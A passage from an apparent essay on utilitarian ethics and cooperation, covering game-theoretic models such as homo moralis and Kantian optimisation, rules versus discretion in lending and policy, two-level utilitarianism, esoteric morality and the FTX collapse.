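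Rob would cooperate if he believed that a single defection would end Maya's cooperation for good, provided the chance of another round was always at least one half. Maya can threaten this, but once he has defected, carrying out the threat lowers the total by 3 in every round. If punishment persuades him to cooperate later, the total rises by only 1 per round, from 5 to 6. She should therefore punish him only if each round of punishment leads to more than three rounds of cooperation on average. If Rob knows they won't play for that long, he has no reason to take her threat seriously.

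A selfish player in Maya's place could more easily make a believable threat, because retaliating against a defector would be in that player's own interest.

Punishment is more worthwhile for a utilitarian if it also deters people who are watching. Regan used this possibility to answer Hodgson's claim that Rex, the utilitarian dictator, could never deter crime. But Regan also thought that if Rex has rarely punished anyone, a single punishment may not change people's expectations enough to justify the suffering. Letting each offender go could then be the best choice every time, even if regular punishment would produce more welfare overall. Rex's decisions at different times are related in the same way as Whiff's and Poof's choices.

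Exploitation can also make cooperators rarer. Suppose a share *q* of the population always cooperates, everyone else always defects, and people meet at random. Cooperators earn 3*q* on average and defectors earn 1 + 4*q*, which is always more. If people copy whoever earns most, cooperation disappears, and everyone earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if all cooperated.

### Homo moralis

Cooperators do better if they meet one another more often than chance would bring about. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out which preferences would survive in a population like this. In their model, people meet in pairs, nobody can see anyone else's preferences, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs spread. The type that survives is *homo moralis*, who partly cares about her own payoff and partly about doing what would be best if everyone did it:

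utility = (1 − *k*) × her actual payoff + *k* × the payoff she would get if everyone did the same

At *k* = 0, she is purely selfish. At *k* = 1, she chooses whatever would be best if everyone chose it, which in a symmetric game is also what rule utilitarianism, in the economist John Harsanyi's version for example, requires. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, have since used the formula to train a language model, an AI system trained on text. In the original prisoner's dilemma, it gives these results:

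| | Utility from cooperating | Utility from defecting | She cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other player cooperates** | 3(1 − *k*) + 3*k* = 3 | 5(1 − *k*) + *k* = 5 − 4*k* | *k* is at least 1/2 |
| **Other player defects** | 0(1 − *k*) + 3*k* = 3*k* | (1 − *k*) + *k* = 1 | *k* is at least 1/3 |

Oddly, someone with *k* between 1/3 and 1/2 cooperates with a defector but defects against a cooperator, because defecting gains her 2 units against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Alger and Weibull also let people randomise between cooperating and defecting. When everyone has the same *k*, in equilibrium they always defect if *k* is at most 1/4, always cooperate if it is at least 2/3, and cooperate with probability (4*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*) in between.

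The value of *k* that survives equals the degree of assortment, which is how much more likely members of one type are to meet that type than members of the other type are. When a new type is very rare, this is the probability that one of its members meets another. If a few newcomers enter an established population, a newcomer who meets another newcomer gets the payoff from both acting as she does. A newcomer who meets a resident gets the payoff from her choice against the resident's.

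Her average payoff is therefore the homo moralis formula, with the degree of assortment in place of *k*. If the residents make the choice that maximises this formula, no newcomer can earn more than they do. If only one choice maximises it, newcomers who choose differently earn less and cannot spread. The residents' preferences are then called evolutionarily stable.

The degree of assortment between siblings is one half if each child takes its values from one parent at random, because the sibling of someone with rare values shares them half the time. When *k* is one half, people cooperate two-thirds of the time in this prisoner's dilemma. Alger and Weibull also imagine business students in classes of 100. New teaching changes the ethics of 40 students in one class, and graduates choose a classmate as a business partner half the time. The degree of assortment is then only about 0.2, so the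 surviving type would always defect in this game. If there is no assortment, pure selfishness survives.

Utilitarians who always cooperate face the same pressure, because people's good intentions do not affect their payoffs in the model. They earn 3, while a rare defector among them earns 5 − 4*k* on average, where *k* is now the degree of assortment. The defector does better if assortment is below one half. If newcomers can also choose at random, utilitarians need assortment of at least two-thirds to be safe.

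This result assumes an idealised population in which people cannot choose their partners or recognise who is trustworthy. It concerns which preferences would survive, not which are morally right. When people can see which group others belong to, the model predicts some morality within groups and pure selfishness between them. This pattern conflicts with the utilitarian demand to count everyone's welfare equally.

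### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer explained cooperation differently. His cooperators can have ordinary, even selfish, preferences, but they ask what they would want everyone to do. He called this Kantian optimisation, after Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Homo moralis, by contrast, has unusual preferences but reasons in the ordinary way, taking the other player's choice as given. In the prisoner's dilemma, Roemer's cooperators each prefer a payoff of 3 from joint cooperation to 1 from joint defection, so both cooperate.

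The method also works when people are in different positions. Suppose the owners of several boats of different sizes are overfishing a lake. Each owner asks whether she would be better off if they all changed their fishing effort by the same percentage. They reach what Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium when no owner would want any such change, up or down. The owners can cooperate in this way without caring about everyone's welfare.

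Kantian reasoning solves the two-button problem when both people use it. Each compares the value if both push, 10, with the value if neither does, 6, and so both push. But a strict Kantian pushes even if she knows that the other person will hold back, and so does a homo moralis with *k* above 0.6. This failure led Regan to reject the rule of doing one's part whatever the others do. A utilitarian could use Kantian reasoning as her decision procedure, but only where she has reason to expect that enough others will do the same.

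We can therefore infer little from the survival of homo moralis about whether utilitarians would survive or keep cooperating, because the two can behave quite differently. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. Otherwise, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. Suppose all residents of a country play A, so they earn nothing from one another. A visitor with *k* = 1, who follows the Kantian rule, chooses at random because that would be best if everyone did it, and half the time she and the resident get nothing. A visitor who maximises the total always plays B, as does a selfish one, so the residents would be better off meeting either of them than the Kantian visitor.

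## Accepting worse single decisions for long-run gain

Whiff and Poof fell short of the best result because neither knew what the other would do. A policy of always choosing the best act can also fail when other people predict it perfectly. The remedy would be sub-optimisation, or accepting a worse result in single cases to keep a rule that does better over the long run.

### A loan that nobody makes

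Suppose Ruth is thinking of lending her savings to Maya, who runs a small clinic. If Maya repays on time, Ruth gains 10 units of welfare and other people gain 2. But in 40% of cases, Maya will find that she could do more good by spending the money on patients when repayment is due. If she did, Ruth would lose 20 units and others would gain 35.

| | Ruth | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth lends and Maya repays** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
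| **Ruth lends and Maya spends the money on patients** | −20 | 35 | 15 |
| **Ruth does not lend** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Maya has discretion, she does whatever is best at the time, so she repays in only 60% of cases. Ruth's expected gain from lending is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she keeps her savings and the total is 0. If a firm rule binds Maya to repay every time, Ruth lends and the total is 12. Following the rule loses 3 units whenever Maya could have done more good with the money, but without the rule Ruth would not lend it to her.

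Hodgson's utilitarians could not tell whether a promise would change anything. Ruth's difficulty is different, because she knows exactly how often Maya will break her word.

The result depends on Ruth, the lender, being self-interested rather than utilitarian, which is why Maya needs the firm rule. If Ruth counted everyone's welfare equally, she would accept discretion, which has an expected total of 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 15 = 13.2. She would lend even if she gave other people's welfare only a little over 13% of the weight she gives her own, because they can expect to gain 15.2 from the loan under discretion.

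An impartial lender might still prefer the rule if Maya makes mistakes. Suppose half of her breaches are mistaken, and the average total after a mistaken breach is *x*. The expected total under discretion is then 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.2*x*, or 10.2 + 0.2*x*. The firm rule does better whenever *x* is below 9, which means mistaken breaches only have to produce, on average, more than a quarter less than the 12 that repayment would have produced. If they produce nothing, the firm rule does better when more than one breach in five is a mistake.

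Maya could also break the agreement and compensate Ruth. If the people who gained 35 gave Ruth 30 of it, Ruth would end with 10, just as if Maya had repaid her, and they would still have 5. Ruth would then be willing to let Maya use her discretion. But patients can't hand over their better health. Even where compensation is possible, it only moves welfare from some people to others, so once Maya has spent the money, an act utilitarian has no reason to arrange it, and has a reason not to if arranging it would reduce total welfare. Ruth can rely on compensation only if Maya follows a firm rule about paying it.

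An act utilitarian can reply that Maya should count the damage to future lending. If one breach would permanently end all lending to her, she would give up 12 units on each later loan to gain 3 now. She should then repay whenever the chance of another loan is at least one in five. But this reply works only if lenders discover the breach and react strongly to it.

### Harsanyi's case for moral codes

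In a large society, one broken promise rarely does much damage, but if thousands of borrowers reason this way, lenders will stop lending. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, argued that a rule utilitarian can take this effect into account by considering what would happen if everyone knew in advance that promises of this kind could be broken.

Harsanyi later divided the effects of such knowledge into two kinds, as Riley (2008) explains in *Rule Utilitarianism and Liberal Priorities*. Incentive effects occur when people work, save or invest because they expect others to respect the results. Assurance effects are the security and independence that people enjoy when they know what to expect from others. Property rules and a firm rule about repaying loans can each have both effects.

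He modelled the choice of a moral code as a game with two stages. An impartial observer first chooses a code for everyone. People then pursue their own aims within the limits of the code, each responding to what the others are likely to do. To compare codes, the observer must predict the equilibrium under each one and add up the welfare in it. In Ruth's case, the observer doesn't assume that she will be impartial. The observer predicts no loan under discretion and a loan under the firm rule, and so chooses the rule.

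According to Riley, Harsanyi admitted that incentive and assurance effects matter only because people favour themselves and those close to them. Saints would work and save even if they didn't own the proceeds, and wouldn't mind if a poor borrower failed to repay them. This is consistent with the figure of 13.2 for an impartial lender.

Harsanyi also claimed that rule utilitarians would coordinate better, and this advantage doesn't depend on anyone being selfish. He imagined 1,000 people who strongly favour a measure and 800 who will vote against it. Voting is slightly inconvenient, so an act utilitarian supporter will vote only if she thinks her vote may be decisive, which requires exactly 800 other supporters to vote. Harsanyi thought this so unlikely that most supporters would stay at home and the measure would fail. Rule utilitarians must all follow the same rule, so if they can choose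 only between everyone voting and nobody voting, they all vote.

*Consequentialism and voting*, a philosophy blog post, challenges Harsanyi's claim that an act utilitarian would need to be reasonably sure that all the other supporters of a measure will vote before voting herself. It uses an example similar to his, in which the measure passes only if all 1,000 supporters vote. Suppose each person loses 1 unit of utility by voting, and the measure is worth 2,000 units in total. If the other 999 vote, one more vote produces a net gain of 1,999. Otherwise, it produces a loss of 1. An act utilitarian should therefore vote if she sees at least a 1 in 2,000 chance that all the others will.

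So act utilitarians have more reason to vote than Harsanyi thought, but like Whiff and Poof, they may still settle on an equilibrium in which nobody acts. A commenter on the post pointed out another equilibrium, in which everyone votes with the same probability, about 99.2% with these numbers. The measure then passes only about once in 2,000 attempts, even though nearly everyone goes to the trouble of voting each time.

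A rule that everyone must vote can also be wasteful. If there is more than an even chance that illness or forgetfulness will keep at least one supporter away, the expected benefit of the measure is less than the total inconvenience of going to vote. Rule utilitarians would then do better to stay at home, and a sensible choice of rule would account for this.

### Governments and the flood plain

Economists were working on the same problem in public policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule, even when it knows exactly what effects its policies will have and society agrees on what counts as a good outcome.

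For example, suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, the best policy is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. People who foresee this will build there unless the law forbids it. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the public benefits most if anyone may copy it, but if the government always allowed copying, inventors would have less reason to invent.

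Economists call such plans time-inconsistent because a plan that is best when the government makes it is no longer best when the government has to carry it out. In Kydland and Prescott's account, this can happen even to an intelligent policymaker who considers the whole future, because she can no longer influence decisions that people have already made based on what they expected her to do.

Their main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its usual level only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose unemployment equals 5% plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, and the harm to society equals the square of the inflation rate plus six times the unemployment rate. If people expect stable prices, the government can reduce the harm from 30 to 21 by creating 3% inflation, which cuts unemployment to 2%. But if people understand how the government decides,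 they will expect 3% inflation. Unemployment then stays at 5%, and the harm is 39. The government would have done better to bind itself to stable prices, which would have kept the harm at 30.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises that the problem can arise even when all households are identical, without any conflict between rich and poor or other groups. But identical households can each still put themselves first. If they all cared only about total welfare, none would build on the flood plain when the levees would cost more than the house was worth, and inventors wouldn't need patents to motivate them. The government is in Maya's position, and the households are in Ruth's.

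### One step back, two steps forward

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed this kind of restraint in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He compared natural selection to a climber who only goes uphill and so gets stuck on the nearest small peak. People, by contrast, can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, or turn down a good offer and wait for a better one.

Act utilitarians can also accept a present loss for later benefits, because they count those benefits when judging an act. A student who gives up several years' wages to train as a doctor may be choosing the best act available. Maya's problem is harder because Ruth has already made the loan by the time Maya has to repay it, and repaying may not bring enough later benefit to justify the loss.

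Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Maya could also bind herself in advance, by signing a contract with a penalty that would reduce total welfare by more than 3 units if she failed to repay. Repaying would then always be her best act, so Ruth would lend and Maya would never incur the penalty. An act utilitarian should be glad to sign, since the contract raises total welfare from 0 to 12.

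Where no such contract exists, Maya may have to become the kind of person who keeps her word. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even selfish people have reason to do this. His "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with people disposed to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating, as long as cooperation leaves her better off than no cooperation. A "straightforward maximiser" cheats whenever she would gain by it. If people can partly tell the two types apart, constrained maximisers get chances to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss.

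Whether the constraint is beneficial depends on how well people recognise one another. Suppose half the population in the original prisoner's dilemma are constrained maximisers and the rest are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *a*. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she is fooled into cooperating with probability *b*. In all other cases, both players defect. A constrained maximiser's expected payoff is then 1 + *a* − *b*/2, and a straightforward maximiser's is 1 + 2*b*, so the constrained maximiser does better if *a* is more than two and a half times *b*. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time, straightforward maximisers must fool them less than 32% of the time.

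Gauthier's argument concerns self-interested players, who may care nothing for one another. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, places him among those who try to derive morality from rationality. Utilitarians don't need his solution to the original prisoner's dilemma, because they have no wish to cheat there. But a utilitarian who wants to borrow from Ruth has a problem similar to a selfish borrower's. Ruth will refuse either one if she expects that borrower to break the agreement too often, and both could gain by showing that they are firmly disposed to repay.

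Gauthier also thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed. He imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational so that an armed robber's threats will no longer work on him. Taking the drug may be rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, Maya may do the most good by becoming someone who always repays, even though some of her repayments produce 3 units less than spending the money would have.

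### Rule worship and collapse

That gap of 3 units is the basis of a famous objection. In *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics*, Smart (1973) accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship". If they ultimately care about human happiness, he asked, why should they follow a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good on this occasion? He thought it irrelevant that following the rule is usually best. He also didn't think it mattered that everyone obeying the rule would be better than everyone disobeying it, since some people can obey while others don't.

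David Lyons argued in 1965 that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. As Smart summarises the argument, whenever breaking a rule would do more good, a rule that allowed that exception would be better. If we keep adding exceptions, we end up with rules that require exactly what act utilitarianism requires. The exceptions can depend on what other people have done, so a rule against walking on the grass can apply differently to the first person who crosses and the thousandth.

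Smart doubted that any list of exceptions to a rule could be complete, because unforeseen situations will always arise. He concluded that the only rule sure to match act utilitarianism in every case was "maximize probable benefit" itself.

Ruth's loan shows where the argument can fail. Suppose we amend "repay your loans" to "repay your loans unless you could do more good with the money". The amendment improves what Maya does with any loan she receives, but it stops Ruth from lending, and the total falls from 12 to 0. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi called the claim that the two theories are equivalent "definitely false", mainly because it ignores how rules affect expectations and incentives.

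But if Ruth were impartial, the same amendment would raise the expected total from 12 to 13.2. Leaving aside coordination problems like the vote, Lyons's argument is strong for a society of reliable and fully impartial people, but much weaker for people who favor their own interests.

Hooker adds that people have to learn the rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), he proposes ranking codes by the expected good of teaching them to each new generation and getting most people to accept them, rather than by the good that perfect obedience would do. Suppose a simple code would produce *n* units of good once people accepted it, and a more complicated and demanding code *n* + 5. If getting people to internalise the simple code uses up 1 unit and the complicated one uses up 7, the net results are *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better.

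Long lists of exceptions would also bring back the self-serving bias and mistrust that Hooker expects in a society where people decide each act by calculating its consequences. He assumes that teaching will never reach everyone, so the best code must include rules for dealing with people who reject it. He suggests 90% acceptance as a reasonable figure for comparing codes.

These points answer Lyons better than Smart. They explain why we should teach Maya a simple rule, but not why she should follow it when she can see that breaking it would do more good. Hooker has a separate reason for following the rule. He believes rule consequentialism offers the best impartial justification for moral rules that people find convincing on reflection, so he doesn't have to start from a commitment to maximise the good. That may make his position consistent, but it doesn't help utilitarians who value rules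 only for their effect on welfare.

Smart's objection also assumes that Maya *knows* a breach would be best. If half of her apparently justified breaches are mistakes and she can't tell which, the expected total from any one of them is halfway between 15 and *x*, the total from a mistaken breach. When *x* is below 9, this is less than the 12 from repaying, so an act utilitarian should repay too. Smart could therefore accept Maya's fallibility as a reason to follow the rule. The conflict remains when Maya can reliably tell that breaking the agreement would do more good, but Ruth would not have lent if she had expected Maya to act on that knowledge.

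### When a rule should give way

Harsanyi wanted moral rules to hold except in extreme emergencies, and would excuse people from promises that caused excessive hardship. His test for an exception is to weigh the good it would do against the harm that would follow if everyone knew about it in advance. By this test, a rule with some exceptions is better for Maya than an absolute one, because Ruth will lend as long as she expects Maya to break fewer than one agreement in three. Maya should reserve exceptions for the breaches that do the most good.

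Suppose an epidemic breaks out in 2% of cases, and spending Ruth's money on patients would then bring other people 500 units. Ruth would lose 20, for a total gain of 480. If Maya may break the agreement only in an epidemic, Ruth's expected gain is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, so she still lends. The expected total rises from 12 to about 21.4.

Maya may see an epidemic where there is none. Suppose each false alarm costs Ruth 20 and helps nobody, and so produces 32 units less than repayment. A breach in a real epidemic produces 468 units more than repayment, so the exception is worth having even with 14 false alarms for every real epidemic. Ruth would then lose her money 30% of the time and would barely be willing to lend. An ordinary justified breach gains only 3 units, so one equally bad mistake would cancel the gains from ten of them. Maya can therefore be wrong far more often about emergencies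 than about small improvements and still produce more than she would by always repaying.

Exceptions for emergencies need more caution when people can bring the emergency on themselves. Houses on a flood plain may need urgent protection, but people built them there because they expected it. Few people would believe a government that promised to let the houses flood, so banning construction is likely to work better than threatening to withhold help. Excusing loan repayments during an epidemic is safer because hardly anyone would start an epidemic to avoid repaying a loan.

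It also matters who decides that an emergency exists. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because people can easily see when a policymaker departs from them. They suggested making policy rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by delaying new tax and monetary rules by two years. That delay would be useless in an epidemic. Ruth might be more willing to accept the exception if a public health office, rather than Maya, declared the emergency.

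Some utilitarians think certain rules should never have exceptions. Riley argues that the best code would give absolute priority to some basic rights, including Mill's right to choose freely in matters that concern only oneself. Harsanyi rejected rigid priorities and thought people should accept a very small loss of liberty for a large reduction in inequality. A person who refuses to make even worthwhile exceptions may also seem more trustworthy, which could make an absolute rule more valuable.

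But Smart was right that nobody can list every emergency in advance. A general exception for preventing disasters covers the unforeseen cases, though it leaves Maya some discretion. Ruth can accept that discretion if Maya uses it rarely enough.

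## Living by rules while believing only welfare matters

Ruth will lend to Maya if Maya breaks her agreements rarely enough. So Maya has to keep her word on ordinary days, even though a justified breach would gain 3 units, while believing that the rule matters only for the welfare it produces. Utilitarians have tried to explain how one person can do both. The philosopher Bernard Williams, a leading critic of utilitarianism, thought the combination was unstable.

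### Hare's two levels

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, divides moral thinking into two levels, intuitive and critical. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they examine a case in full detail and look for the judgment that is best overall for everyone involved.

Hare imagined two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he always thinks critically and needs no principles. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot think critically and must get his principles from other people. Everyone is a bit like both. How often a person should think critically depends on how far she can trust herself, and Hare did not believe philosophy could settle that.

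He wanted firm principles for several reasons. Someone who approached every situation afresh would be like a driver who had to work out at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. Like Hooker, he also expected people to favour themselves, and to "cook" their calculations under stress.

Hare refused to call these principles rules of thumb, because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. He imagined smuggling a woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage and lying to the guards. He would be quite sure that he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

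Guilt of this kind can make a rule firm without making it absolute. Suppose Maya's upbringing leaves her unwilling to break her word unless she expects the breach to gain more than 50 units. She will repay Ruth on ordinary days but spend the money on patients in an epidemic, when a breach gains 468. A little self-deception won't make her default on an ordinary day, because she would have to overestimate the gain by more than 47 units. Ruth only needs to know how reluctant Maya is to break her word and doesn't have to follow her calculations.

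Hare chose principles by weighing the good or harm each would do in a given kind of case by how often such cases occur. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe crashes and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one. He thought critics of utilitarianism mistakenly focused on rare cases like the 5%. Their favourite example is a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man and who knows that nobody will find out. Hare replied that this horrifies us because we hold a principle that works well in the cases people actually meet.

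One weakness, he admitted, is that if people can set a principle aside for a better moral reason, they can also set it aside for a selfish one and take what he called a "moral holiday".

### Railton's devoted husband

Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (1984) describes a "sophisticated consequentialist" who wants to lead the life that does the most good but doesn't assume that calculating is the way to do it. Railton counts friendship, knowledge and other things as good in themselves alongside happiness, but his argument also works if only welfare is good in itself.

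His example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda and usually sees her every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt.

Railton says Juan's trip is the wrong act. But a man who could have stayed at home would have been less devoted to Linda, and might also have become more cynical and self-centred. If the extra trips lose 5 units of good a year and a colder character would lose 20, Juan does more good by remaining the kind of man who makes the trips. A utilitarian can therefore approve of a character that sometimes leads a person to knowingly do less good than he could.

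Juan is still a consequentialist because he would change his way of life if he thought it morally indefensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that this standing condition itself spoils a friendship, however rarely Juan thinks about it. Their objection has less force against promises. Linda may mind that Juan's devotion is conditional, but Tom, who is waiting with a hired van, mainly needs Maya to turn up as she promised.

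### Theories that recommend disbelief

Derek Parfit took the idea further in *Reasons and Persons*. A theory is indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well than they would with other motives. It is self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory instead. Parfit argued that neither feature makes a theory false.

Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to follow Kant's morality. Utilitarians would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase utilitarianism from human memory. In Railton's view, this would show only that believing a theory can have bad effects even if the theory is true. Similarly, a patient may recover faster if she overestimates her chances, but her optimism is not evidence of what those chances were.

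*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes Parfit's view, arguing that whatever prevents people from achieving a theory's aims when they act on it may also do so when they use it to choose their dispositions. If Maya is too biased to judge a single breach, for example, she may also choose a rule with convenient loopholes. This danger is real but probably smaller than that of bias in judging a single breach, because when she chooses the rule, she doesn't yet know which loopholes she will want and has no repayment due that day.

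Complete self-effacement would also leave nobody able to revise the rules when circumstances changed. Hare similarly said that people could not all be proles all the time, because somebody has to select the principles. So either each person must remember the utilitarian reasons for the rules some of the time, or a few people must remember them for everyone else. Williams attacked both arrangements.

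### Williams on the divided mind

Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that dispositions such as honesty and loyalty work only if the people who have them don't see them as tools. An honest person cares about the truth for its own sake, while a utilitarian theorist regards that care as a means of producing welfare. Two-level utilitarians answer that people can take the theorist's view in a "cool hour" of reflection and the honest person's view the rest of the time. Williams replied that the theorist and the honest person are the same person, who would need a kind of deliberate forgetting to stop her theory from weakening her commitments under pressure.

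Suppose Maya's repayment is due and patients are waiting. She feels strongly that she must repay, but she remembers that she values this feeling only because it usually leads to good results. She may then wonder whether today is an exception.

Hare answered that it must be possible because he did his own moral thinking on two levels. We can't tell from his testimony how many others could do the same, but there are everyday parallels. A recovering alcoholic may refuse every drink while knowing that the rule matters only for its effects and that one glass would do little harm in itself. Her case is easier than Maya's, though, because one drink may lead to relapse, while a promise broken in secret may have no further consequences.

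*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes another strategy, which treats concern for particular people as already part of utilitarian motivation. Someone who cares about everyone's welfare cares about Tom's, and doesn't have to see him as a means to a larger total of welfare. This accounts for friendship better than for promise-keeping, because Maya can care about Tom directly and still give no weight to her promise to him.

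Williams had raised a further problem in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). Smart held that we should praise and blame people when doing so has good effects, whether or not their acts were right. But blame changes people's behaviour partly because they take it as a judgment on whether they deserve it. If everyone knew that others were blaming them only for the effect, blame would influence them somewhat less. Williams added that a utilitarian who knew this would find it hard to blame herself. This is awkward for Hare, because guilt makes Maya's rule firm.

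### Rulers, ruled and secrets

The other arrangement assigns the two attitudes to different people. A small group knows that the rules are merely useful, and everyone else believes the rules bind them. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors.

He thought such a society would have to be manipulative. The rulers would have to prevent or resist public demands that were not based on welfare, and they would probably need coercion to do it. They also could not innocently believe that the division was natural, since they themselves hold that people's attitudes are things to alter whenever that would do good.

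Henry Sidgwick had described the moral side of this arrangement in *The Methods of Ethics*, in a passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*. He considers a utilitarian who sees that an exception to an ordinary rule would do good, but fears that announcing the exception would weaken the rule among people who would misuse it. Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do something, and recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. He also concludes that it may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others, and to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world".

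Sidgwick also wrote that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He admitted that ordinary moral opinion rejects these ideas, and he thought this rejection was useful.

Philosophers call such a theory esoteric. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) defines a theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions.

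De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They accept that a theory that judges acts by their consequences will sometimes favour doing secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. Brad Hooker, replying in *Publicity in morality*, agrees that this follows for act consequentialists, because they also judge acts of recommending and blaming by their consequences. He notes that De Lazari-Radek and Singer see strong reasons to avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances. The dispute is therefore about unusual cases and whether a true morality could contain them.

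John Rawls thought that principles of justice had to meet a publicity condition. People should be able to accept them while knowing that everyone else does too. In *Political Liberalism*, as quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he says that a conception of justice may be inadequate for a democracy because its content "renders it self-defeating when it is publicly recognized".

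Railton objects that a publicity condition assumes from the start that consequentialism is wrong, because it exempts the act of teaching a moral theory from judgment by its consequences. He answers the charge that secrecy invites manipulation by arguing that the spread of any way of making decisions could lead to abuse.

Publicity is a good test of whether a practice will last, because people talk, publish and leak, though Railton may be right that it is no test of truth. Rule utilitarians pass the publicity test more easily than act utilitarians. Harsanyi's impartial observer, for example, compares moral codes on the assumption that everyone will know which code is in force.

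### What happens to trust when the secret comes out

A secret breach looks attractive because nobody reacts to it, so its expected value depends heavily on the chance of discovery. Suppose Maya's clinic promises donors that it will spend their gifts on children, and she could produce 3 extra units of welfare by secretly spending one gift on adults. If donors found out, the clinic would lose future gifts worth 600 units. Maya estimates the chance of discovery at 0.4%, which makes the expected loss 2.4 units and the net gain 0.6. But few people can tell a 0.4% chance from a 1% chance, and at 1% the expected loss is 6 units, so each such breach would do 3 units of net harm on average.

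Donors may also learn about the doctrine without catching anyone acting on it. Allan Gibbard's defence of promising relied on a public record of kept agreements, but that record contains only the breaches people have discovered. If it shows 4 breaches in 100 promises, donors may feel safe. If they then learn that the clinic's managers approve of secret breaches, and suspect that nine in ten go undiscovered, they would estimate 40 breaches from the same record. Reassurance won't help much, because managers would deny making secret breaches whether or not they had given them up.

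Singer's own reputation is a mild example. In 2002 he wrote that if advocating a very demanding morality led to worse consequences, "we ought to advocate a less demanding morality", and he cited Sidgwick's distinction between private and public advice. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer later proposed a rough target of giving 10% of income to charity. Caplan suspects him of hiding how much he thinks people should give, and takes the 2010 paper as strong confirmation.

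That paper is weak evidence of deception. Singer had explained in print why he might ask for less than he thought right, and people who want to mislead the public rarely publish their reasons. But the paper shows that a defence of secrecy, even a candid one, gives readers reason to doubt what its author says elsewhere.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion of it was missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use their deposits. He called himself a utilitarian and was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good.

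Earlier that year, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play, and keep playing. Each round multiplies expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left by then is about one in 840.

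At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he thought utilitarian justifications of rules against lying and stealing didn't work, and that he thought the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. On her account, he had rejected the two-level view outright.

Bankman-Fried denied intending to defraud anyone, but the jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, saying that he had known his conduct was wrong and regretted only a bad bet on the chance of getting caught. The jury did not have to decide whether a moral theory had influenced him.

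Some evidence also counts against that influence. Shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told a *Vox* reporter that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who had encouraged him to earn money to give away, condemned the fraud that month and pointed to earlier writings in which he and others had urged respect for ordinary moral constraints. In 2024 MacAskill doubted that the fraud had come from a careful calculation of costs and benefits.

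Bankman-Fried's case alone cannot settle the matter, because he also had the ordinary motives for fraud, including wealth, status and the wish to save a failing business. Many people with no interest in utilitarianism have committed similar crimes. His philosophy might have led him to take the money, made it easier to excuse afterwards, or had no effect. His taste for risk might also have attracted him to the philosophy. To separate these possibilities, we would need to compare utilitarians with otherwise similar people who had the same opportunities to steal.

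### Chappell's defence

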